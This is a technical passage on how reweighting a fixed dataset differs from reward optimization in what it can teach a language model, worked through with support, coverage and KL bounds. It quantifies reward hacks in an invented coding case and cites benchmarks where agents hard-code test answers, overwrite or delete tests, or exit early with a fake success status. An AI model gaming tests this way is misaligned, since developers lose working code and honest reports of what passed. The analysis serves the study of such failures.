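# Reweighting a fixed dataset and optimizing a reward: what each can make a model do

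## Training on weighted examples and training on a reward

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a huge body of writing, and then train it further to answer questions, write programs or carry out tasks in the way they want. Much of this later training uses two kinds of procedure. In the first, developers collect example outputs, decide how much each should count, and train the model to imitate them in that proportion. In the second, they let the model produce its own outputs, score them, and change the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The two procedures share most of their mathematics and often much of their code, but they differ in what a model can learn from them, including what it can learn to do wrong.

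A *behaviour* is one complete output or course of action, such as an answer, a program or a sequence of steps on a computer. A *policy* is the model as a probability distribution over behaviours, which gives each behaviour y a probability π(y | x) for a task x. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product of token probabilities, each depending on the task and the tokens so far. Murphy (2025) sets this out in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is one reason log π appears so often below.

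### The two procedures

Likelihood training means adjusting the model's parameters so that its policy gives more probability to recorded behaviours. Pre-training does this with text from the web. Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, does it with prompts and good responses to them. *Reweighting* adds a single number per example:

1. Collect tasks together with behaviours that people or models produced for them. Nothing joins this *fixed dataset* once training begins.
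2. Give each record a *weight* of zero or more, taken from a score, a human judgement or a formula.
3. For each record, work out which change of parameters would make that behaviour more probable, and multiply that change by the weight.
4. Add up the results, take a small step in that direction, and go round again over the same records.

Giving good records a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0 amounts to *filtering*. A common alternative is *exponential weighting*, where the weight equals exp(reward/β) and a smaller β favours high-scoring examples more strongly. If two records differ by 0.5 in reward, the better one counts about 1.6 times as much at β = 1 and about 148 times as much at β = 0.1. Murphy describes the same method in offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a static log. This method weights the logged samples by the exponential of their estimated value, then fits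 the policy by maximum likelihood.

*Reward optimization* replaces the stock of records with a supply that the model itself keeps producing:

1. Take a task and let the current policy produce one or more behaviours. This is *fresh sampling*.
2. Score each behaviour. The score is its *reward*.
3. For each sample, work out which change of parameters would make it more probable, and multiply that change by the reward.
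4. Take a small step, throw the samples away, and return to step 1 with the changed policy.

This is REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that many later methods build on. The score may come from a suite of automatic tests or from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Scoring is attractive because, as Murphy notes, people often find it easier to judge an answer than to write a good one.

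However, the score is usually only a stand-in for what the developer wants. A developer who wants correct software can't measure correctness directly, so they run tests. The score used in training is a *proxy reward*, and a *reward hack* is a behaviour that scores well on the proxy but defeats its purpose. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of coding models, argues that the reward specifies the objective only in part, so training reinforces a reward hack just as it would a real solution. Reweighting has the same problem when the weights come from a proxy score, because a high-scoring hack in the dataset gets a high weight.

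The last tool is a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log [ p(y) / q(y) ],

the average, over behaviours drawn from p, of the log of how much more probable p makes them than q does. It is zero when the two agree, and infinite when p gives probability to something that q rules out. The order of the arguments matters. Likelihood training on weighted records lowers KL(weighted data ‖ policy), where the weighted data give each record a probability in proportion to its weight. In reward optimization the divergence often appears the other way round, as a *KL penalty*: developers subtract from the reward a multiple of KL(policy ‖ reference model), the *reference model* being the one from which fine-tuning started. The penalty makes it costly for the policy to wander far from where it began.

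### The two gradients

Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, that is, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. Then ∇ log π(y) is the direction that makes behaviour y more probable. Leaving out the task x to keep the lines short, reweighting follows

Σ_i w_i ∇ log π(y_i), with y_1, …, y_N the fixed records,

and reward optimization follows

E[ r(y) ∇ log π(y) ], with y sampled from the current policy π.

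The first line is the gradient of the weighted log-likelihood. The second is the gradient of the expected reward, Σ_y π(y) r(y). Changing the parameters changes π(y) but not the score r(y), so this gradient is Σ_y r(y) ∇π(y). Since ∇ log π(y) equals ∇π(y)/π(y), we can replace ∇π(y) with π(y) ∇ log π(y), which turns the sum into an average over samples from π. We never have to differentiate the scorer, so it can be a test suite, a person or a game engine.

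Both lines multiply ∇ log π(y) by a coefficient. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) writes a single loss in which both the distribution that actions come from and the coefficient on each action can vary. In plain SFT, the action is the recorded token and the coefficient is 1, and reweighting changes only the coefficient.

Multiplying a record's loss by 3 multiplies its gradient by 3, and so does putting three copies of it in the dataset. Calling the number a weight, a loss multiplier or a reward doesn't change the gradient. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) uses logged conversations and their rewards, notes that the resulting gradient is algebraically the same as for SFT on examples weighted by reward, and implements the method by modifying an off-the-shelf SFT routine. It is therefore hard to tell from "reinforcement learning" in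 a method's name whether the model ever generates new outputs during training.

Reweighting a fixed dataset can still have large effects. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) multiplied the loss on each token in the dataset by the probability that the model already gave that token, and changed nothing else. On five mathematics benchmarks, the average accuracy of one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, rose from 15.9% before training to 18.0% with ordinary SFT and 31.6% with reweighting on the same data. The difference was much smaller for LLaMA-3.2-3B, which scored 3.2% with ordinary SFT and 4.7% with reweighting, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the model.

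The other slot, the source of the behaviours, cannot be exchanged as freely. For example, *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a response a reward of 1 if it is correct within a length limit and 0 otherwise, and finds that the policy gradient then has the same form as the gradient of ordinary SFT. This method filters answers that the current model has just written, so the pool of answers changes as the model changes.

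Wu and colleagues also rewrote the SFT gradient as an average over samples from the policy. The reward is 1 for a sample that exactly matches the recorded answer y*, and an extra factor of 1/π(y*) compensates for how rarely a match occurs. If a recorded answer has 500 tokens and the model would choose each with probability 0.9, the model would produce that exact answer about once in 10²³ attempts, and the factor would be about 10²³. The identity holds, but no one could train by waiting for a match, and Wu and colleagues offer it only as a theoretical lens. Training on a dataset can therefore teach a model behaviour that it would never have reached by sampling, but only if someone put that behaviour in the dataset.

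A procedure halfway between the two shows where they part. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, studied an algorithm that samples a batch from the current policy, takes S gradient steps on that frozen batch with the rewards as weights, and only then samples again. With S = 1 it is REINFORCE. With a single batch and no resampling, it is reweighting. Suppose the batch came from a policy π_old and the rewards are non-negative. The average update is then

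Σ_y π_old(y) r(y) ∇ log π(y).

Dividing π_old(y) r(y) by its sum over all y gives a probability distribution, which is the old policy reweighted by reward. The update is a gradient step that reduces the KL divergence from this distribution to the policy. At the first step π equals π_old, so the update matches the true gradient of expected reward. From the second step on, the policy has changed but the batch is still the same, so the model is fitting a fixed target until a new batch sets a new one. Repeated new batches can move the policy well past the first target.

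Which coefficients are safe also depends on where the behaviours come from. Implementers of REINFORCE usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from every score to make the updates less noisy. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged because ∇ log π(y) averages to zero over samples from π. It generally does not average to zero over records from another source, so subtracting a baseline there changes what the model learns. The subtraction can also make a coefficient negative. Training then lowers the recorded behaviour's probability and is no longer reweighting, which requires every weight to be zero or positive.

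A training loop that samples from the model may still be reweighting a fixed dataset. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) has the model attempt each training question twice and weights the expert's recorded solution by the share of failures: 1 if both attempts fail, 0.5 if one does, and 0 if neither does. The model's attempts only set the size of the step, and the direction always comes from the expert's solution. A model can also sample a next token at each point of a recorded answer, but the text before that point still comes from the record, so the model never follows its own choices to the end. The two procedures differ in what appears inside log π. If only recorded behaviours ever appear there, the method is reweighting.

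### Three supports

The *support* of a distribution is the set of behaviours that it gives nonzero probability. Arguments about what training can and cannot produce often depend on this term, which could refer to the support of any of three distributions.

The recorded examples have the smallest support, which is the finite list of behaviours in the file. The weights apply only to behaviours on this list, so an absent behaviour has no weight to raise.

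In offline reinforcement learning, the process that produced the file is called the *behaviour policy*, whether it was a group of human writers, an older model or a mixture. Its support includes everything it might have produced, even rare things that the file lacks. Theory is usually about this distribution, while practice works with the file. In the exponential-weighting recipe in Murphy, for instance, the formula for the target multiplies the behaviour policy by exponential weights, but the implementation weights the logged samples. The two would match if the log were endless, but with a thousand records they can differ on exactly the rare behaviours that matter most for safety.

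The third support is that of the neural network being trained. The network computes a score for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so, as *The Invisible Leash* (2025) points out, a network with finite scores and no masking gives positive probability to every finite text that the generation rules permit. In this literal sense, training never adds a behaviour to a language model's support or removes one.

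The literal sense is of little use for predicting what a model will do, since a probability of 10⁻²³ looks the same as zero in any test. *The Invisible Leash* therefore distinguishes the nominal support from an empirical support, which includes a question when at least one of a finite number of sampled responses passes verification. Training can raise a correct answer's probability from negligible to observable without changing the nominal support. Decoding, the step that picks tokens from the probabilities, can narrow the possible outputs further. *Top-b* (2026) proposes a decoding method that considers only tokens whose probability is at least a certain fraction of the most likely token's. If that fraction is one tenth and the most likely token has probability 0.6, the method excludes every token with a probability below 0.06.

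The same caution applies when the process that produces the examples is a language model, because it too gives nearly every output a nonzero probability. How often the model produces a given output is therefore more informative than whether it could.

### A coding case

To illustrate these distinctions with numbers, suppose a developer has 1,000 records of programs that an earlier policy wrote for coding tasks. An automatic scorer gave each program a proxy reward between 0 and 1. The programs fall into the kinds below, and for simplicity, all programs of the same kind have the same reward.

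| Kind of program | Records | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 200 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Failed attempt | 780 | 0.2 | None |
| Program with hard-coded test answers | 20 | 0.95 | None |
| Program that overwrites the test file | 0 | 1.0 | None |

In a hypothetical example, a scorer deducts a little for slow code, so a program that looks up the expected answers scores slightly higher than one that computes them. A program that overwrites the test file replaces the scorer's result with its own and gets full marks. The earlier policy writes such a program once in 10,000 attempts, and none of the 1,000 recorded attempts contains one.

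Both hacks have real counterparts. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, gives a coding agent a folder with the problem, a solution template, a file of test cases and the script that runs them, and lets it edit all four. The agent can hard-code the tests, read the answers from the test file, or alter the testing files so that they always pass. *EvilGenie* also holds back some of the original test cases, without telling the agent, to check for solutions that fit only the visible ones. *Coding or Cheating?* lists similar tricks in environments built from public software repositories, such as deleting tests and exiting early with a success status.

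In the invented case, none of the records contains an overwrite of the test file, but the policy that wrote them overwrites it at a known rate of one in 10,000. Whatever network the developer trains next will also give overwriting the file a nonzero probability, which nobody has yet measured.

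## Working out what a set of weights can produce

A fixed dataset and its weights together define a distribution that anyone can compute before training starts. Let p(y) be the share of the records that contain behaviour y, and let w(y) be the weight on those records. The *target distribution* is

q(y) = w(y) p(y) / W, with W = Σ_y w(y) p(y),

where W is the average weight over the dataset. This is the weighted data distribution towards which likelihood training pushes the policy. A trained network can miss q in several ways, so the limits below are exact for the target and only approximate for the model.

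### Limits on the target

Dividing both sides by p(y) gives q(y)/p(y) = w(y)/W. A behaviour with three times the average weight becomes three times as common in the target, and one with a tenth of the average weight becomes a tenth as common.

If no record contains a behaviour, p(y) is zero, and so is q(y) under every choice of weights. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The In-Sample Softmax for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state the same limit for the policy that maximizes estimated value minus a KL penalty, weighted by β, for leaving the behaviour policy. The solution multiplies the behaviour policy's probability for each action by exp(value/β), so an action with zero probability under the behaviour policy still has zero probability.

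The expected reward under q is a weighted average of the recorded rewards, so it cannot exceed the highest one. In the coding case, the highest recorded reward is 0.95, and the expected reward reaches it only if all the weight goes to programs with hard-coded answers.

There is also a limit on growth. Suppose that no weight exceeds c times the average, and let A be any set of behaviours. Then

q(A) = Σ_{y in A} w(y) p(y) / W ≤ c p(A),

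so no set of behaviours can become more than c times as common as it was in the data. The set A can be anything, including a kind of behaviour that nobody has labelled or thought of. If 1% of the recorded programs have a security flaw that the scorer doesn't check for, and c is 7, then at most 7% of the target has the flaw. It gets that high only if every flawed program carries the maximum weight.

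For a filter that keeps the best tenth of the records, c is 10. For exponential weights, c is at most exp(range of rewards/β). With rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The second bound is useless for a dataset of 1,000 records, because c can never exceed the number of records. Computing c from the actual weights is better and takes one line of code.

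### Several answers per task, or only one

A language model answers one task x at a time, so the formula applies to each task separately: q(y | x) is proportional to w(x, y) p(y | x). Any factor of the weight that is the same for every answer to a task cancels out. It changes how much that task counts in training but not the target distribution q(y | x).

If each task has only one recorded answer, reweighting can't shift probability from one answer to another. The target gives that answer probability 1 for any weight above zero, whether 0.01 or 100. The weights can still matter if the network can't fit every record, since it will fit the heavily weighted ones better.

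*Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) proved a version of this for advantage-weighted regression, a method that gives higher weights to recorded actions that turned out better than expected. When each situation in the data comes with a single action, the method's update converges to copying that action. This condition is common. For example, a robot that sees through a 32 by 32 pixel camera will almost never receive exactly the same image twice.

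They then built a small game to test the problem. The player sees a row of N bits and has five moves, each of which flips one bit. Turning a 0 into a 1 earns a reward of 1 and the reverse earns −1, so the best total is 5. Advantage-weighted regression began to do worse at N = 8, and with 20 to 30 bits it struggled to flip even one zero correctly. Their alternative still played well at N = 30, but it draws several actions from the stored policies for each recorded situation and weights them by a learned estimate of their value. Some of those actions were never recorded, so the alternative is no longer reweighting a fixed dataset.

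### The coding case at β = 0.1

Suppose the 1,000 programs are 50 attempts at each of 20 tasks, and each task has 10 correct solutions, 39 failed attempts and 1 program with hard-coded answers. The pooled figures then hold for each task too.

Multiplying every weight by the same number leaves q unchanged, so let a failed attempt have weight 1. A correct solution scores 0.7 more, which at β = 0.1 gives it a weight of e⁷, or about 1,097. A program with hard-coded answers scores 0.75 more, and its weight is about 1,808. The average weight is

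0.78 × 1 + 0.20 × 1,097 + 0.02 × 1,808 ≈ 256.

Correct solutions therefore rise from 20% to about 86%, a factor of 1,097/256 ≈ 4.3. Hard-coded answers rise from 2% to about 14%, a factor of 7.1. Failed attempts almost vanish, and overwriting the test file stays at zero. The mean proxy reward rises from 0.355 to about 0.905.

| Weights | Correct | Failed | Hard-coded | Overwrites | Mean proxy reward | Effective sample size |
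|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 20% | 78% | 2% | 0 | 0.355 | 1,000 |
| β = 1 | 33% | 64% | 3% | 0 | 0.456 | 893 |
| β = 0.1 | 86% | 0.3% | 14% | 0 | 0.905 | 215 |
| β = 0.05 | 79% | under 0.1% | 21% | 0 | 0.911 | 186 |
| β = 0.01 | 6% | under 0.1% | 94% | 0 | 0.947 | 23 |

Lowering β always raises the proxy reward, but the share of correct programs peaks at about 86% near β = 0.12. At that point almost no failed attempts remain, so lowering β further only moves weight from correct solutions to the hack, which scores slightly higher. A developer who tracked only the proxy reward would miss the drop in correct programs.

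A plain filter does better here. Keeping every program that scores at least 0.9 leaves 200 correct solutions and 20 hacks, so 91% of the target is correct, with the same mean proxy reward of 0.905. The filter gives programs scoring 0.9 and 0.95 the same weight, while exponential weighting at β = 0.1 gives those scoring 0.95 1.6 times as much. In an example where correct programs scored higher than the hack, a sharper preference for high scores would help.

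The last column of the table gives the *effective sample size*, (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i², with sums over all records. It is the number of equally weighted records that would give an average about as precise as the weighted one. At β = 0.1 it is about 215, or roughly 11 programs per task, because the 780 failed attempts have almost no weight. At β = 0.01 it drops to 23, and the target consists almost entirely of the 20 programs with hard-coded answers.

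Effective sample size also appears in offline reinforcement learning. In *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) bound the error in estimating a reweighted policy's performance from recorded returns, where a return is the total reward of one recorded sequence. Their bound depends on the sum of the squared weights, after scaling the weights to add up to 1. The effective sample size is one divided by that sum, so the estimate becomes unreliable when a few sequences have most of the weight. They also note that the bound can fail when the weights depend on returns that are partly due to luck.

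### What a file says about rare behaviours

Overwriting stays at zero in every row of the table only because the file happens to contain no attempts that overwrite. If attempts are independent and the earlier policy overwrites in one of every 10,000 on average, a file of 1,000 attempts has a 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%, chance of containing no overwrites. The developer would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

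The developer sees only the file and has to infer a behaviour's rate from it. If the behaviour appears in each record with probability p, the chance of finding no examples in 1,000 records is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on the rate. For larger files with no examples, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of records. A file of 1,000 records with no examples is therefore compatible with a rate 30 times as high as the true one.

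Even this bound is justified only if someone could recognize the behaviour in a record and all the records are equally informative. Suppose only one of the 20 tasks lets the program write to the test file. Overwriting is then possible in only 50 attempts, and the upper bound for that task is close to 6%.

A single record can change the target a lot. If one of the failed attempts had been an overwrite, with its proxy reward of 1.0, it would have received about 1.2% of the target at β = 0.1 and 87% at β = 0.01. With an endless log from the same policy, overwriting would receive about 0.1% of the target at β = 0.1 and 41% at β = 0.01. So when the weights strongly favor high scores, this hack is missing from the target only because no overwrite happened to be sampled, and another batch from the same policy could contain one.

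### Coverage

A developer can also start from the other end, with a policy π* that they would like to obtain, and compare it with the data. The *coverage coefficient* is

C = max_y π*(y) / p(y).

Setting each weight to π*(y)/p(y) makes the target equal to π*. The average weight is then 1, and the largest is the coverage coefficient, C. Weights of at most c times the average can therefore produce exactly those policies whose coverage coefficient is c or less. In the coding case, a policy that writes only correct solutions, in their recorded proportions, has a coefficient of 5. A policy that always overwrites the test file has a coefficient of 10,000 relative to the earlier policy and an infinite coefficient relative to the dataset.

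Guarantees for learning from fixed data depend on this number because it converts errors on the data into errors under the new policy. If e(y) is the size of the error in an estimated reward, then

Σ_y π*(y) e(y) ≤ C Σ_y p(y) e(y).

An average error of 0.01 on the data can become an average error of 0.05 under a policy with C = 5. With C = 10,000, the inequality allows an error of 100, which is too large to be a useful bound when rewards are between 0 and 1. With an infinite C, good estimates on the data put no limit on the error elsewhere.

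For tasks with several steps, theorists usually take the ratio of how often a policy takes an action in a given state to how often that state and action appear together in the data. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines *concentrability* as the largest such ratio over all steps and all policies under consideration. A standard offline algorithm needs more records as concentrability grows.

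In a one-step task with k possible answers, the coefficient for covering every policy is at least k, however carefully someone collects the data. Any dataset must give at least one answer a share of 1/k or less, and some policy gives that answer every time. For programs or essays, k is astronomically large.

*Single-policy concentrability* is a weaker condition that compares the data with only one target policy, usually the best one. It is enough for some offline methods, notably pessimistic ones, which lower the estimated value of actions that the data barely cover. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) notes that a large coefficient raises the number of samples needed even in otherwise simple problems. If the coefficient is infinite, no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions, such as that similar actions earn similar rewards, which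 the data alone cannot confirm.

Coverage shrinks quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose that at every step the earlier policy makes the target policy's choice with probability 0.9. It then completes the target's whole sequence 35% of the time over 10 steps, 0.5% over 50 steps, and less than 0.003% over 100 steps. The coverage coefficients for whole sequences are about 3, 190 and 38,000. A file of 1,000 records would contain about 350 copies of the 10-step sequence, about 5 of the 50-step one, and probably none of the 100-step one.

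The step-by-step ratio can be much smaller than this when many routes pass through the same state. Xie and colleagues give the example of a video game with a huge number of possible screens but few underlying states. The best coefficient any dataset could achieve for that game depends on the number of underlying states, not on the number of screens. Text doesn't have this advantage if the state is everything written so far, because two different texts never reach the same state.

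### When recorded steps combine

So far each weight has applied to a complete behaviour. Many methods for training agents instead weight each step separately and train a policy that depends only on the current situation. The policy can then combine recorded steps into a sequence that appears in no record.

In an example task with two steps, the agent first goes left, which earns 1, or right, which earns 0. Both lead to the same hallway, where going up earns 0 and going down earns 1. The dataset has two records, left then up and right then down, and each earns a total of 1.

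If the weights apply to whole records, the two records get equal weight. The target for a policy that remembers how it reached the hallway is then to follow each recorded route half the time, which gives an expected total of 1.

Suppose we weight each step by the exponential of the reward still to come divided by β, with β = 0.1. In the hallway, going down gets about 22,000 times the weight of going up. At the start, left and right get equal weight, since each led to a total of 1. An agent that sees only its present location will go left half the time and then almost always go down, which earns 2. Its expected total is about 1.5, higher than the best total in the data. A method that also values each first step as if the best recorded second step followed it would value left at 2 and right at 1, so it would choose the unrecorded route nearly every time.

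The ability to combine steps from different records is one of the main attractions of offline reinforcement learning, but it weakens any argument that a model is safe because the dataset contains no harmful sequence. Suppose an agent deletes an old backup and leaves the working folder alone in one record, and keeps the backup and wipes the working folder in another. Each record leaves one copy of the data intact. If the agent sees the same thing after the first step in both records, it can learn to delete the backup and then wipe the folder.

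Weighting whole sequences doesn't by itself prevent this. Hong and colleagues compute a weight for each sequence but use it to sample single steps, so a policy that sees only the present state can still mix steps from different sequences. In the hallway example, either equal weights or plain imitation with no weights would give each of the four possible routes a probability of one quarter.

What a set of weights can produce depends on the policy's memory. If a language model distinguishes between different histories, the target allows only next tokens that follow exactly the same text in some record. Generating from the target one token at a time therefore always produces a recorded answer, even when every token has its own weight.

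The growth limit gets looser for whole answers, though, because growth compounds across tokens. If the weights can make the token at each position up to 1.1 times as common, a 100-token answer can become up to 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, times as common, unless its probability reaches 1 first. So a developer who weights individual tokens can't use the largest token weight as the growth limit for whole answers.

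### Methods as choices of weight

Several well-known methods differ mainly in the weights they choose and in what the weights apply to.

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, wanted robot arms to learn their own motor commands. They turned each reward into a non-negative number with an increasing function. Their algorithm alternates between weighting each recorded action in proportion to its transformed reward and fitting the policy to the weighted actions. For the simple policies they used, the fitting step is ordinary weighted least squares, the same calculation that fits a line to points of unequal importance. Later work usually uses exp(return/β) as the weight.

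The steepness of the reward function acts as 1/β, and adjusting it during learning made a small example converge four times as fast. Only a single round of the method is strictly reweighting, because after an initial stage of random movements, the simulated arms kept trying new commands under the current controller. Least squares also averages the recorded commands, and the average of two good commands may be a bad one that was never recorded. Peters and Schaal therefore gave each local controller a small region in which averaging is safe.

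*Advantage-weighted regression* (Peng et al., 2019) gives each recorded step the weight exp((R − V)/β), where R is the reward that followed the action and V is an estimate of what the behaviour policy would usually get from the same state. For any one state, V cancels out of the target, but subtracting it stops easy states, where everything gets a high reward, from dominating the training. Peng and colleagues also cap the weights, which lowers c. In the coding case, capping the weight of a hard-coded program at that of a correct solution would leave the target about 91% correct, but a developer would have to know where to set the cap. The published method normally keeps collecting data, and becomes a fixed-data method only when collection stops.

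Hong and colleagues designed their trajectory weights for datasets with many poor sequences and a few good ones. Standard offline methods stay close to the average recorded behaviour, so they make little use of the good sequences in such data. Their weights maximize the average return plus a bonus for spreading the weight widely, and are again exponential in the return. Without the bonus, all the weight goes to the best recorded sequence. Hong and colleagues added the weights to three standard offline algorithms and to plain imitation, and tested them on 62 datasets. The weights helped greatly where a few sequences had returns far above average, but did not help where returns were nearly all alike. This fits the limit on expected reward, since reweighting can only use differences that are already in the data.

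Their derivation assumes that the same actions always produce the same result. Without that assumption, exponential weights can favour an action that occasionally gets lucky over one that earns more on average. Suppose half of 1,000 records show a safe action that always earns 0.5, and half show a gamble that earns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.1, the 50 lucky gambles get so much weight that the target assigns 94% probability to the gamble. The weighted records average about 0.97, but a policy that followed this target would earn about 0.13, less than the 0.30 from equal weights. Estimating each action's average reward before taking the exponential avoids this mistake if the estimates are good.

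Xiao and colleagues change a different part of the formula. They divide out the data frequency because, when the data come mostly from a poor policy, multiplying by it limits how much the target can improve. An action then needs only to appear in the data, and its probability depends on its estimated value alone. If each kind of program in the coding case counts as one action, this change would raise hard-coded answers from 2% to 62% at β = 0.1. The target still contains only actions found in the data, but c rises from 7 to 31, and a behaviour's rarity in the data does much less to keep it rare in the target.

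*RLHF in an SFT Way* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies exponential weighting to language models in a method called Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR). It starts from the usual goal of training from human feedback, maximizing a reward model's score minus a KL penalty. The best policy for this goal gives each answer its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by a constant Z(x) for each prompt. VAR minimizes the KL divergence of the trained model from this policy, without sampling from the model as it changes. If the training answers come from the reference model, this is the same as fine-tuning on them with weights exp(r/β)/Z(x).

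Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it can't change which answer ranks higher under the target. Du and colleagues estimate it from the answers in a small batch. Estimating it from separate samples from the reference model gave almost the same average benchmark score, 68.3 against 68.4.

In practice, the training answers came from existing preference datasets, not from the reference model. The target is therefore those datasets multiplied by the weights, and the datasets limit what the weights can produce. In one of the two experiments, the researchers also kept only the highest-scoring of four answers to each prompt. This left one answer per prompt, so the weights could only change how much each prompt counted. The reported comparison doesn't include unweighted training on the same answers, so it doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

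The other experiment compared VAR with GRPO, which samples groups of new answers during training and scores them against each other. On Qwen2.5-3B, VAR raised the average reward from about 40 to 67.3, and GRPO raised it to 68.2. VAR took 42 minutes per pass through the data, while GRPO took almost three hours. On Llama3.2-3B, VAR scored slightly higher, with 61.5 against 60.3. The reward model that supplied VAR's weights also graded the results, so the scores measure success on the proxy. They suggest that for ordinary helpful and harmless conversation, where the datasets already contain good answers, a developer can get most of the available proxy reward without generating new ones.

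## Checking whether the trained model stays within its data

The network trained towards the target distribution q gives some probability to every unrecorded behaviour, even though q gives them none. How much probability an unrecorded behaviour gets depends on the starting model, the parameters it shares with recorded behaviours, and when training stops.

### What the loss leaves open

For a single task, the weighted loss is

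−Σ_y q(y) log π(y).

Only recorded answers contribute to this sum. The loss reaches its lowest value, the entropy of q, when π equals q. Anywhere else it exceeds this minimum by exactly KL(q ‖ π). If the excess is ε, then all unrecorded answers together have a probability of at most

1 − e^(−ε).

A developer can compute this bound, because the entropy of q depends only on the records and their weights. If the excess is 0.05, the model gives unrecorded answers a total probability of at most 4.9%. However, the excess adds up over tokens. For a 500-token answer with an average excess of only 0.01 per token, ε is 5 and the bound is 99.3%, which rules out almost nothing.

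Even a tight bound limits only the total. In the coding case, the loss would be the same whether the 4.9% consisted of harmless variants, such as correct solutions with a renamed variable, or entirely of programs that overwrite the test file. In the second case, those programs would be 490 times as common as under the earlier policy.

Most tasks given to a deployed model are not in the dataset. These tasks have no records, weights or target, so the model's answers depend entirely on how it generalizes.

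When answers share parameters, reweighting a dataset can raise the probability of an answer that isn't in it. Consider a tiny model with three answers, A, B and C, and one adjustable number d. It scores A at d, B at d/2 and C at 0, then applies the softmax. The dataset contains only A and B. If they have equal weight, the best fit gives A 61.6%, B 26.8% and C 11.6%. If all the weight moves to B, the best fit gives each answer a third, so C's probability nearly triples even though C never had any weight. Large networks can fit their data far more closely, but they also use the same parameters for many answers.

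An unrecorded answer can become more common for a while even when each answer has its own separate score. Suppose the starting model gives A 98% and gives B and C 1% each, and only B has any weight. Training in small steps lowers A's probability quickly, and until B has grown enough to replace A, C gains part of the probability that A loses. C rises from 1% to about 4% before falling towards zero, so stopping training near the peak leaves C about four times as likely as it was at the start.

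### When the weights lose their effect

The weights can also matter less than the target suggests. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) studied *importance weighting*, which weights examples so that data from one distribution can be used to represent another. A small model can't fit every example, so the weights influence which ones it gets wrong. A network that can fit them all perfectly doesn't have to make this trade-off.

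They trained image classifiers on 5,000 images of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with weight ratios between the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images a classifier labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the weights and that share had no clear relation. They then compared 17 differently weighted classifiers, each a majority vote over nine runs. On average, 82% of these classifiers agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of runs that differed only in their random starting point.

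The effect of the weights also faded in BERT, a pre-trained language model, during fine-tuning to judge whether two sentences meant the same thing. But this took over 100 passes through the data for the most extreme weights, while developers usually fine-tuned BERT for three or four. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameter values, preserved some of the effect, and so did batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples from one class had a clear effect that weighting the loss did not undo.

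*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated part of this work on toy data and small images, and again found an early effect that faded. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of this fading. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes, as a practical difficulty, that how much of the effect the remedies restore depends on settings unrelated to the weights.

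Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a broader result (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training). Their result covers weights that change during training, including methods that keep raising the weight of whichever examples the model finds hardest. The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model that predicts numbers and has more parameters than examples:

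1. Each training step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the recorded inputs.
2. The total change is therefore always some combination of those inputs, whatever the weights.
3. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every example exactly.
4. If the training error goes to zero, every choice of weights must end at that combination. The weights affect the route and the speed.

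Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Unweighted training, importance weighting and a method with changing weights all reached the same parameters. A small L2 penalty made no difference. A penalty 100 times larger produced different models, but none of them fitted the data fully. Zhai and colleagues proved that this trade-off also holds for very wide networks. If a regularized model's training error stays below ε, its predictions differ from those of unweighted training by at most a constant times √ε.

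These theorems apply only if the model is linear or a very wide fully connected network, training continues long enough, and each record's weight settles at a value above zero. They therefore don't cover a filter that gives some records a weight of zero, which fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that removing examples still works. For classification, the closest match to predicting the next token, the proof for wide networks also requires an L2 penalty.

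The most important condition for language models is that the network can fit every record at once. It can't when the dataset has several different answers to the same prompt, because their probabilities can't all be 1. The best fit is then q, which depends on the weights however long training lasts. With 50 attempts at each task, as in the coding case, the weights still affect which program the model starts to write. Once a program's text differs from all the others, only one recorded continuation remains, and the weight affects only how fast the model learns it. The same is true of a task with only one recorded answer, so a developer who wants to keep the model from learning a bad answer there has to delete the record.

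Most fine-tuning runs are short, so the weights on the records usually still matter when training ends. A developer can check this by training a second model on the same records with equal weights. If the two models behave alike, the weights had little effect.

### Losses that push answers down

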